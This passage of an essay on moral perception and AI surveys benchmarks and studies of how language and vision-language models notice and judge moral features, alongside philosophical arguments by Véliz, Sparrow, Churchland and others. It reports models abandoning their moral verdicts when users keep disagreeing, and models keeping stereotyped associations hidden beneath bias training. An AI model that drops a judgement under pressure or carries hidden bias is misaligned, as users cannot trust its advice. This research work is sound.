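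To tell the two apart, they propose writing unfamiliar cases that a model can't have memorised, and designing some of them so that the obvious guess is wrong. They also propose repeating each case in different words and formats, because models can give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple-choice or asks for a short reply. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices.

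The proposal that bears most directly on noticing is to change one detail of a case at a time. Some changes should affect the answer and others shouldn't. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether the lie comes on a Monday or a Tuesday. The same method would work for the train:

| Change to the case | Should the advice to John change? |
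|---|---|
| The bags hold pillows instead of groceries | Probably |
| The woman gets off at the next stop, in ten seconds | Yes |
| John has a broken leg | Yes |
| The woman's coat is green instead of blue | No |
| It is Tuesday instead of Monday | No |

A model needs to get both kinds of change right, because one that always advised John to stand would pass the last two rows, and one that reacted to every new detail would pass the first three. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests whether models react to irrelevant details by adding short emotional stories or pictures unrelated to the moral question. According to a later paper by Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, such material can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases that aren't very ambiguous.

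This method still depends on someone deciding which details matter, and a detail that a model can rightly ignore in one country may matter in another. Haas and colleagues accept that moral norms vary between cultures, which they call the problem of pluralism, and suggest that researchers may need separate tests for different cultures.

It is also unclear how consistent a competent model should be. Irrelevant details affect people's judgements too, and we don't usually conclude that people have no moral competence. May thinks current AI systems lack competence, but he also argues that nobody yet has the tests to establish whether they have it, so the cautious conclusion would be that we don't know.

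### Tests of newer models

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports the most optimistic recent result. Lazar also worked on the experiments by Kilov and colleagues. The paper re-examines MoReBench, a 2025 collection of moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, a philosopher had written a checklist of points that a good analysis should include. When models analysed the dilemmas freely, strong ones typically covered only 60 to 75 per cent of the checklist.

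Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison is unfair, because a good analysis doesn't have to mention everything. They therefore had the models write checklists, as the philosophers had done. Another AI model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged how many of the philosopher's points each list covered, giving more weight to important points. The table shows the results for 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Points captured in a checklist | Points covered in a free analysis |
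|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers list. But the small models' scores are suspiciously high. Mistral 7B's checklists captured slightly more of these considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, although Mistral 7B is far weaker at most things. Perhaps picking out moral considerations is easy, or perhaps a long list of general points, such as "considers everyone affected" and "weighs short-term against long-term effects", would capture much of almost any checklist.

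Researchers could distinguish these explanations by scoring each checklist against a dilemma it wasn't written for, as a simple control. If 70 per cent of the points were still captured, the original score would provide little information about the particular case. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's checklist a second philosopher would capture.

Zhu and Lazar's other results leave the same doubt. They compared the philosophers' checklists with those of 11 models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2 Pro and Qwen 3.5 397B. Even in 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, the models had 2.26 times as many points that the other side lacked. However, many of the models' extra points were about how to reason well, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion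 or separating facts from assumptions. Both sides had similar numbers of points about consequences, harms and benefits (878 from the models and 917 from the philosophers), and the philosophers more often added consequences specific to the case.

Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 check the philosophers' checklists against MoReBench's own rule that points should be general. After they replaced the 44 per cent of points that broke the rule, the average score for free analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent across the same 11 models and two smaller ones, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 4B. Some of the original points were probably too demanding because they combined several requirements. But a more general point is also easier to satisfy without noticing anything particular about the case. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored within about one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.6 after the change, so the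 revised test barely separates weak models from strong ones.

The dilemmas in MoReBench also come with the morally relevant features already highlighted. Zhu and Lazar say that a model could do well on their task and still fail in messier situations, where it has to work out for itself what matters. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Kilov and colleagues. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 might handle Ethan's visit much better than the 2025 models did, but their scores on a checklist for a tidy dilemma can't show whether they would.

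Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, goes further. He says that by all appearances the best models now have the morally informed perception that seemed out of reach a few years ago. He invites sceptics to give a leading model a philosophical puzzle or a personal dilemma, and expects it to usually respond more sensibly than most people would. That may well be true, but someone who describes her dilemma has already noticed it, so her question doesn't test whether the model would have. A better test would be to ask a model to plan Ethan's route to his next appointment, include his notes from the visit, and see whether it mentions the children.

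### Moral labels for pictures

The writer of a case chooses what to describe, but a photograph can include many details that nobody chose. The main collection of photographs for research on morality is the Socio-Moral Image Database, which Damien Crone and colleagues published in 2018. Sun and colleagues used it for most of the pictures in their study of brain responses. According to *MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025), the database contains 2,941 images and more than 820,000 ratings from 2,716 people. The ratings cover the five original categories of moral foundations theory, which include care and authority.

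Condez and colleagues used the database to change how an AI model called CLIP represents pictures. CLIP turns each picture or piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. It is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a photograph of a dog has an embedding close to that of the words "a dog". This makes CLIP good at matching pictures by subject or appearance. Their version, MoralCLIP, also learns to match them by moral content.

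Each picture and caption has a set of labels that say which foundations it upholds or violates. Condez and colleagues define the moral similarity of a picture and a caption as:

- moral similarity = 2 × (number of labels they share ÷ number of different labels they have between them) − 1

The moral similarity of two items is 1 if their labels are identical and −1 if they share none. For example, if a picture shows violations of care and fairness but a caption describes only a violation of care, they share one label out of two, so their moral similarity is 0.

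The training then reduces a combination of two errors:

- total loss = (1 − λ) × CLIP's usual loss + λ × moral loss

The moral loss is the average squared difference between the similarity of two embeddings and the similarity of their labels. If the embeddings in the example had a similarity of 0.6, that pair would add 0.6² = 0.36, and training would push them apart. The researchers compare each picture only with other pictures' captions when computing this loss, so a photograph of a nurse can move closer to a sentence about sharing food. The weight λ sets how much moral similarity counts, and the best version used 0.4.

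To test MoralCLIP, the researchers ranked pictures by their similarity to a given picture and measured how near the top those sharing a moral label with it appeared. A perfect score is 100. Ordinary CLIP scored 42.1 and the best version of MoralCLIP scored 71.7. For captions, the score rose from 38.7 to 61.8. Training CLIP on the same pictures without labels raised the picture score only to 43.0, or to 53.8 when the researchers also swapped captions between pictures with the same labels.

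Given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake as a search query, ordinary CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP returned scenes such as people working together, two people talking and someone with a dog. MoralCLIP's results have more to do with morality, but they also show how coarse the labels are. A picture of someone with a dog may suggest care in general without showing anything that calls for a response.

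The labels also aren't very reliable. Only 2,401 of the 15,000 training pictures came from the database, and a program trained on the database labelled the rest. When people checked 200 images, the program's agreement with the majority was moderate for care (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and close to chance for authority (0.02). People didn't agree with each other very well either. The database's own labels average everyone's ratings, which hides differences between cultures. MoralCLIP has learned something about how people typically classify pictures, but its only label for what Joan noticed would be a general one for care.

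Ordinary CLIP seems to represent some information about morality despite its low score. Its embeddings mostly mix pictures of good, bad and neutral things together, apart from some groups such as weapons and animals, but information can be present without forming groups. Yujin Jeong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise immoral actions from CLIP's embeddings of text alone, then used it on CLIP's embeddings of pictures with some success. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported something similar for BERT, an early language model. They found a direction in its embeddings of short phrases that ordered actions from bad to good, roughly as people had rated them.

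These studies suggest that a model can learn some moral distinctions from ordinary training, but they don't show that it uses them. To test that, researchers would need to change the relevant part of the model's representation and see whether its answers change as predicted. A direction in the representation that separates "kill" from "help" is also weak evidence that a model can find the one important fact in a long description.

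### The same dilemma as text and as a picture

Vision-language models accept pictures and text and answer in text. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether six such models respond to the same moral facts in pictures and in text. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, and the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL.

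The researchers built a program that generates dilemmas in the style of a simple video game. It can change one thing at a time, such as how many people would die, whether the decision-maker would benefit, or someone's age or profession. It produced 84,240 examples, and the models met each dilemma in three ways:

1. In text mode, the model read a short description.
2. In image mode, it saw a picture of the scene with the description written on it.
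3. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out the writing, and then answered from its own notes.

Caption mode helps explain why a model does badly with pictures. If the model does well when given its own caption instead, the information was available to it, and the amount of detail wasn't the problem.

One set of 2,105 examples varied only how many people would be saved and how many sacrificed, from one saved and ten sacrificed to ten saved and one sacrificed. In text mode, Llama 3.2 chose to act about 10 per cent of the time in the first situation and 60 per cent in the second. In image mode, it chose to act 30 to 35 per cent of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA rarely acted in text mode but almost always did in image mode. Most models behaved much the same in caption mode as in text mode. The larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one.

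People disagree about whether the numbers should decide such cases, but it is hard to argue that they should matter in text and not in a picture. Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people, which they say pictures tend to trigger, but the comparison doesn't explain much. All six models could copy the writing from the pictures with over 95 per cent accuracy, so they could read the numbers when asked to. They may make less use of writing inside a picture than of ordinary text, in which case the problem isn't specific to morality. Asking non-moral questions about the same pictures, such as which of two groups is larger, would test this.

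The pictures also have the important facts written on them, so even image mode tests whether a model uses a fact more than whether it finds one. EgoNormia, a 2025 test by MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues, is closer to ordinary perception because it uses first-person videos. Models have to work out which social norms apply, and Zhu and Lazar report that the best models at the time did far worse than people.

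### Verdicts that flip

If a model's verdict depends on the morally relevant facts, it should not change when those facts stay the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, using photographs and accompanying text from an existing collection in which experts had labelled what was morally wrong. They tried five ways to change the verdicts of 23 models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3 families.

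| What the researchers did | Average share of verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Made the model's answer begin with the opposite verdict | 62.8% |
| Had the user keep disagreeing, up to five times | 59.1% |
| Added a misleading cultural, historical or legal justification to the text | 42.5% |
| Wrote that justification on the picture instead | 24.7% |
| Put a tick or a cross on the picture | 12.5% |

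The overall average was 40.3 per cent, and individual models ranged from 26.6 per cent for InternVL3-14B to 54.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Larger models weren't always steadier. When the user kept disagreeing, the largest InternVL3 model changed its verdict about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent for the smallest. But in the Gemma 3 family, the largest model changed its verdict about 90 per cent of the time, more often than the smallest.

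Most of these flips don't show that a model failed to notice something. A model that changes its verdict when a user insists may still represent the same facts and change only what it says, just as a passenger can see that he ought to give up his seat and let a friend talk him out of it. Forcing a model to begin with the wrong verdict is an even less natural test, because the model then has to contradict itself to correct it. The false justifications are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues intended them to leave the moral situation unchanged, but a new claim about the law or someone's past can sometimes bear on what is right.

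The ticks and crosses are the best test of moral salience here, since a green tick on a photograph gives no reason to approve of what it shows. They changed about one verdict in eight on average, which is a real weakness but a much smaller effect than the headline figure. There was also no human comparison, and social pressure changes people's judgements too, as Latané and Darley showed by seating students in a smoke-filled room with two calm strangers.

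All 23 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and none had more than 38 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Yang and colleagues did test models from OpenAI and Google, but only small, cheap versions. Neither study included a leading model from 2026, so their error rates may not apply to the strongest systems now in use. Zhu and Lazar tested the newest models in any of these experiments, but only on tidy written dilemmas.

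## Whether an AI system could count as perceiving moral features

Suppose a ticket-checking robot on Joan's train stops beside the woman with the heavy bags and asks John whether she could have his seat. Joan would naturally say the robot noticed the woman's distress. A sceptic would say it matched the angle of her arms to a stored pattern and followed its instructions. They could agree about everything the robot did and still disagree about whether it perceived a moral feature, because accounts of moral perception have quite different requirements.

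### Five possible requirements

| Requirement | Who imposes it | What the robot would have to do or be |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable discrimination | Churchland's prototype theory; McGrath's account of moral knowledge | Tell people who need a seat from people who don't, even in unfamiliar carriages |
| Unprompted attention | Vance and Werner's attentional moral perception | Pick up the woman's distress while checking tickets, and act differently because of it |
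| A grasp of why it matters | McDowell; Haas and colleagues' idea of moral competence | Change its response when the reason for helping disappears, but not when her coat changes colour |
| Emotional response | Emotional accounts, such as James Hutton's | Feel concern for her, or have a state that does the same work |
| Conscious experience | Contentful moral perception | Have experiences, some of which represent moral properties |

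To discriminate moral features, a system must do more than register an event that happens to be wrong. Even the dog in Audi's example does that, as does a security camera that records a stabbing. The system must respond differently to a stabbing and to a stage fight that looks much like one.

The word "attention" can mislead here because it also names an operation inside most current language models. For each piece of text it processes, the model combines information from other pieces in proportion to the weights it gives them. A large weight on the word "distress" might reflect grammar rather than moral importance. Better evidence that a ticket-checking robot notices moral importance, and not just unusual things, would be that it interrupts its work for a woman in distress but not for an equally unusual hat.

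Haas and colleagues propose testing whether a system grasps reasons by changing one detail of a case at a time. McDowell sets a stricter condition, that a kind person acts as she does because the situation requires it. He could still be unsure whether a system met that condition even if it passed every test we thought of.

Hutton (2023) argues in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* that emotions supply something attention leaves out. The robot's camera could stay on the woman's hands without her trouble mattering to the robot, and Werner's observer without empathy might be in much the same position. Engineers could give the robot a state that interrupts its other tasks, directs its camera and lasts until she sits down. Concern plays a similar role in people. Whether the robot's state would be an emotion depends on whether emotions have to be felt.

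In *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?*, Werner lists three typical characteristics of perceptual experience. It is conscious, meaning there is something it is like to have it, it helps justify beliefs about one's surroundings, and it helps guide action. A robot's visual states could guide its actions, and perhaps justify beliefs, even if the robot had no conscious experience. People with blindsight, who have lost conscious sight in part of their visual field through brain damage, can often point to objects there, but philosophers disagree about whether they perceive those objects. If they do, perception doesn't require consciousness. Contentful moral perception would still require it, because that thesis is about experience.

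*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin and others, compared AI systems with indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises the report as finding that no system at the time met the criteria, but that some future ones plausibly could. That finding is three years old and depends on disputed theories.

### Churchland's prototypes and Guarini's network

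The best case for machine moral perception starts from Churchland's theory of how people recognise moral situations. He held that a person recognises one when it produces a pattern of brain activity close enough to a pattern she has already learned, which he called a prototype. On his view, moral perception works like any other perception, including recognising faces.

Suppose a layer of a network has only three neurons, each with an activation between 0 and 1. After training, scenes in which someone needs help tend to produce a pattern near (0.9, 0.7, 0.1), while scenes in which someone is just waiting produce one near (0.2, 0.1, 0.8). The woman with the bags produces (0.7, 0.6, 0.3). Her distance from each prototype is:

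- needs help: √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.30
- just waiting: √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.87

The network therefore classifies her as someone who needs help. These numbers are invented, and a brain would use far more neurons, but the principle is the same. Churchland imagined a hierarchy of such regions. One boundary divides morally significant actions from the rest, another divides bad from praiseworthy actions, and smaller regions correspond to lying, betraying, stealing and so on. A situation is ambiguous if it falls near two prototypes.

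Churchland supported his account with a patient known as Boswell, whom Antonio and Hanna Damasio had studied. An infection had damaged both of Boswell's temporal lobes. His visual system worked normally, but he couldn't recognize negative emotions in people's faces, and he made up innocent explanations for pictures of threatening scenes. This suggests that seeing a scene clearly isn't enough to register what is wrong in it. But the case doesn't show that Boswell had lost moral prototypes, since anyone who can't see fear in a face will miss much of what is wrong.

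The theory also explains how moral perception can be fast. Like DesAutels, Churchland later argued that explicit rules would take too long to find and apply. In a trained network, every connection shapes the response at once, so the network doesn't have to search a list of rules.

Marcello Guarini tested the idea on a small scale in the 2000s with simple recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and retain some information about earlier items. Each case specified who acted, who died, whether the act was killing or letting die, and a motive or consequence. In one case, for example, Jack might kill Jill in self-defence; in another, he might let her die to make money. The network had to classify the act as acceptable or unacceptable, and training adjusted its connections whenever it was wrong. It learned the training cases and then classified most of the new ones as Guarini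 intended, although nobody had given it a moral rule.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who denies that moral judgement needs principles, suggested that neural networks could show how people manage without them. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses such networks to question this. A network that has learned to classify cases has also learned which ones resemble each other. Guarini argues that people can partly describe these resemblances with standards short enough to take in, for example that a certain motive counts against an act. He also thinks principles help people revise their classifications. If two cases differ in only one respect but get opposite verdicts, people have to ask whether that difference should matter so much.

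Guarini showed that a network can learn a small set of moral distinctions from examples. His result is only weak evidence about noticing, because his cases were pre-highlighted, like Emma's, and contained hardly anything except morally relevant facts. Current language models process far messier material, so they are a much better test of Churchland's theory than anything available when he proposed it.

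*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue ethics, which fits Churchland's picture of morality as a set of skills. A system built this way would still learn what counts as a virtuous response from whoever chose its examples or corrected its errors.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against weapons that choose their own targets. One of their arguments runs roughly as follows:

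1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, or taking a fact to count in favour of an act.
3. Machines can't have these attitudes.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it chooses only legitimate targets.

Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a soldier who enlists because he longs to kill people of another race, but who shoots only enemy combatants. Most people would object to sending him, even though he breaks no rules. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection to the machine could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

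The third premise is the weakest. The argument was about weapons competent in a single narrow field, so it applies less clearly to a system that can discuss its targets, its orders and the laws of war. The philosopher Jen Semler argued in 2025 that an entity without consciousness could still respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. If she is right, we would need to examine how a particular system works before denying that it acts for reasons. But a system's ability to state a reason isn't enough to show that the reason guided what it did.

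Even if the argument succeeds, it mostly doesn't apply to noticing. Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as failing to detect a fact that bears on the decision, and accept that machines might make fewer empirical mistakes than people. A weapon that detects that a figure in a doorway is a child has the crucial fact right, whatever we conclude about its reasons for holding fire. Purves and colleagues also mention a disagreement about whether psychopaths recognise moral facts but are not moved by them.

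### Véliz's robot and the groceries

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, discusses a robot much like the one on Joan's train. It sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz says that the person's struggle isn't a reason for the robot, only an instruction, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Her argument has four steps:

1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must value things and understand what it means to harm or benefit someone.
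2. Valuing and understanding of this kind require sentience, which includes at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.
3. Algorithms aren't sentient.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons, and they aren't moral agents.

Her title refers to imaginary creatures that behave exactly like us but have no experiences. She thinks they could help and harm people, as hurricanes can, without being moral agents. She also rejects James Moor's distinction between machines that can identify and solve ethical problems and full moral agents, which have consciousness and free will. In her view, nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without being sentient, which challenges the idea that a machine could notice what matters.

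According to Véliz, a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough to feel for people whose kind of suffering we haven't experienced. Someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. A 2006 study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues gives this claim some support but also suggests a limit to it. Twelve people born unable to feel physical pain could judge others' pain from their faces about as well as anyone else, but they tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without seeing or hearing the person's reaction. So experience helps people notice pain, but visible cues can make up for much of the experience they lack. These participants knew other kinds of suffering, so we can't draw conclusions from the study about a system that feels nothing at all.

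An obvious objection to Véliz is that a system that responds to moral reasons exactly as a person does has everything moral agency requires. She doubts that any system will get that far. A designer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, and the machine would classify vaccinating children as wrong. The designer could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would still follow a proxy and fail in the next unforeseen case.

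This is a good criticism of hand-written rules, but it is less convincing for systems that learn from many examples. Language models can usually explain why a vaccination is worth a few tears. Joan also relies on proxies, since she sees strained arms rather than the woman's discomfort itself. We need to measure how often a machine's proxies fail, because we can't work that out from the fact that it has no feelings.

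Véliz's other answer, which she considers more important, is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame. She is right to worry about this, but the risk is a reason to hold those people responsible whatever their machines can do, not evidence that the machines lack understanding.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) challenges the link between value and feeling more directly, arguing that AI systems without sentience could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two powers that the political philosopher John Rawls used to characterise persons. Véliz would reply that nobody can have a conception of the good without a feel for what makes life pleasant or meaningful. The two sides therefore disagree about what it means to value something. A machine without feelings might value things if valuing means having stable aims,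 revising them for reasons and giving them up for better ones, but not if it means that things feel good or bad.

### Sparrow's app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. Adam must decide whether the doctors should keep trying to save his father or let him die, in which case his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts, very accurately, what a panel of ethicists would say. He follows its suggestion and sleeps well that night.

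Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly. Someone else could sensibly use an app to calculate mortgage payments or follow a mechanic's advice about a car without further thought. But Adam's decision remains his own, and if he later regrets it, he can't pass his remorse on to the app. Sparrow concludes that machines can't be moral, for these reasons:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who must be able to take responsibility for it and feel remorse if it was wrong.
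2. We can attribute remorse only to something whose life, face and body let us tell real remorse from a pretence of it.
3. Machines have no such life or expressive body.
4. So nothing a machine decides is a moral decision for it, and it can't be ethical.

A similar argument applies to advice. We give weight to the words of someone who has faced a terrible choice, but the same words might be banal printed on a tea towel. Sparrow says a machine could at most give ethical advice in the way a book can.

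Sparrow also says that much of the advice people seek in a moral crisis concerns ordinary facts, such as how well Adam's father would live if he survived, and that such facts are equally useful whoever supplies them. "That woman can't hold those bags much longer" is a fact of this kind. John can look up without knowing whether the robot has ever carried shopping or could be ashamed of ignoring someone. So even if Sparrow is right that a machine can't be a wise adviser or feel remorse for doing wrong, it could still draw John's attention to something he had missed.

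KU News' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* describes a similar middle position. The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu argues that AI systems don't currently have practical judgement. But she thinks transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, provide a functional equivalent that can form maxims from morally salient facts. In Herman's terms, such a system could include the woman's distress in its maxim without being the kind of agent the moral law binds.

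### The problem of relevance

Another argument concerns noticing itself. Almost any fact can matter morally in the right circumstances, as Tsu's yellow shoelaces do when someone has promised to wear them. A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. To perceive moral features, a system must pick out the relevant facts in situations nobody has foreseen.
2. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might be relevant.
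3. A machine can respond only to facts that its designers have listed.
4. So no machine can perceive moral features.

Purves and colleagues give a closely related argument, based on McDowell and Dancy, that no set of rules could capture moral judgement. Both arguments assume that designers have to write down what matters. A learning system, such as Guarini's small network, makes the third premise false, because its designers specify how it should adjust its connections, not which facts are important.

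Learning moves the difficulty from building the system to checking it. *Position* (2026) describes the feature problem: before a system can apply any norm, it has to determine which aspects of a situation are relevant, and no general method exists for this. Some researchers have asked a model to extract the salient features from many variations of a scenario, but this approach doesn't carry over to new kinds of situation. Tests therefore reward a system for finding the features that their designers thought of, so a model that overlooks the same fact as the designers can get full marks.

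*Position* suggests that better ways of representing moral theories would help, since many theories specify what is relevant. That may work for facts that a theory mentions, but probably not for details like shoelaces. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a hypothetical "ethical perception module" that could discover morally important features its designers hadn't encoded. Nobody has shown that such a module works. If it flagged a pattern that no human had considered morally important, we would need a way to tell a discovery from a mistake. This is a new form of Faraci's challenge to human moral perception, and it is harder to answer for a machine because fewer people share its way of seeing things.

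Researchers can reduce the problem by asking several people with different backgrounds, including people like those in the scene, to list what matters in it before anyone sees the model's answer. Another group could then judge any additional points in the model's answer without being told where they came from.

### Inherited blind spots

A network that learns from people can learn to miss the same things they do. Churchland expected a skewed set of examples to produce moral categories that misrepresent the social world. Sparrow warns against teaching machines whatever most people believe, because majorities once accepted slavery.

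Models absorb social associations from text. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied representations of words that a program had learned from ordinary web pages. Names common among White Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. Tests of implicit bias show a similar pattern in people. The program learned only from text, so the association must have come from what people wrote. This fits Haslanger's idea that a schema belongs to a community as well as to individual minds.

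Later training can hide such associations without removing them. In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported that eight models trained to avoid biased statements still made stereotyped associations when asked to pair words, including between race and weapons. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models a short text by a defendant in an imaginary trial and no other evidence. The models convicted about 69 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and about 62 per cent of those who wrote in standard American English. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models described them much more positively.

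These studies test associations and verdicts rather than noticing. Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko came closer to testing noticing in 2024, using sets of computer-generated pictures that were nearly identical except for the apparent race and sex of the person shown. Vision-language models interpreted the ambiguous scenes differently depending on who was in them. Like Sagar and Schofield's drawings of one boy bumping into another, this method has the advantage of holding the act constant.

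Some blind spots may come from how companies turn a language model into a chatbot. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Comparisons between versions of a model suggested that chatbot training was the likely source. A chatbot with this bias might be slow to object to Joan's silence about the gearbox. However, the researchers tested only what models recommend, so their results don't show whether models notice the moral problem.

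All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size now. Human text also contains a great deal of criticism of human prejudice. A model trained on court judgments, novels about slavery and the testimony of passengers whom taxi drivers refused may recognise discrimination that John would miss. Written descriptions probably over-represent what someone noticed, since Joan might write about the woman's distress but John never would. A model is therefore least likely to learn from text the facts that hardly any writer has noticed.

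Researchers could test for inherited blind spots by rewriting Ethan's visit to the home with the boxes and the thin children, changing only the family's names, accent or neighbourhood. If a model mentioned possible neglect in one version and only the cat in another, the family's social category would have affected what the model picked out. A model might miss neglect in a wealthy family or flag it too readily in a poor one.

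### Does it notice, and does it perceive?

A hospital that wants a system to watch for patients in distress needs to know how many of them the system misses, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether it misses some groups more than others. The system can do this job if it reliably tells distress from other states, notices it without being prompted, and has a limited grasp of reasons, so that it doesn't call a nurse whenever someone cries at a film. The hospital doesn't need to settle whether the system has experiences.

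Even if a system passed every practical test, whether it perceives moral features would remain an open philosophical question. If two systems raised exactly the same alarms but only one had conscious experience, the contentful account would imply that only the conscious one could perceive that a patient's treatment is wrong, while Churchland's account would imply that both could. Comparing their alarms would not show which account is right, although the answer might affect whether the systems themselves deserve moral concern.

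People may confuse the two questions. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* reports nine studies with 3,895 participants, who tended to infer moral competence and even moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. A hospital manager who did the same might skip the tests because the system talked sensibly about suffering. A manager convinced by Véliz might make the opposite mistake and reject a system that reliably caught what tired nurses missed.
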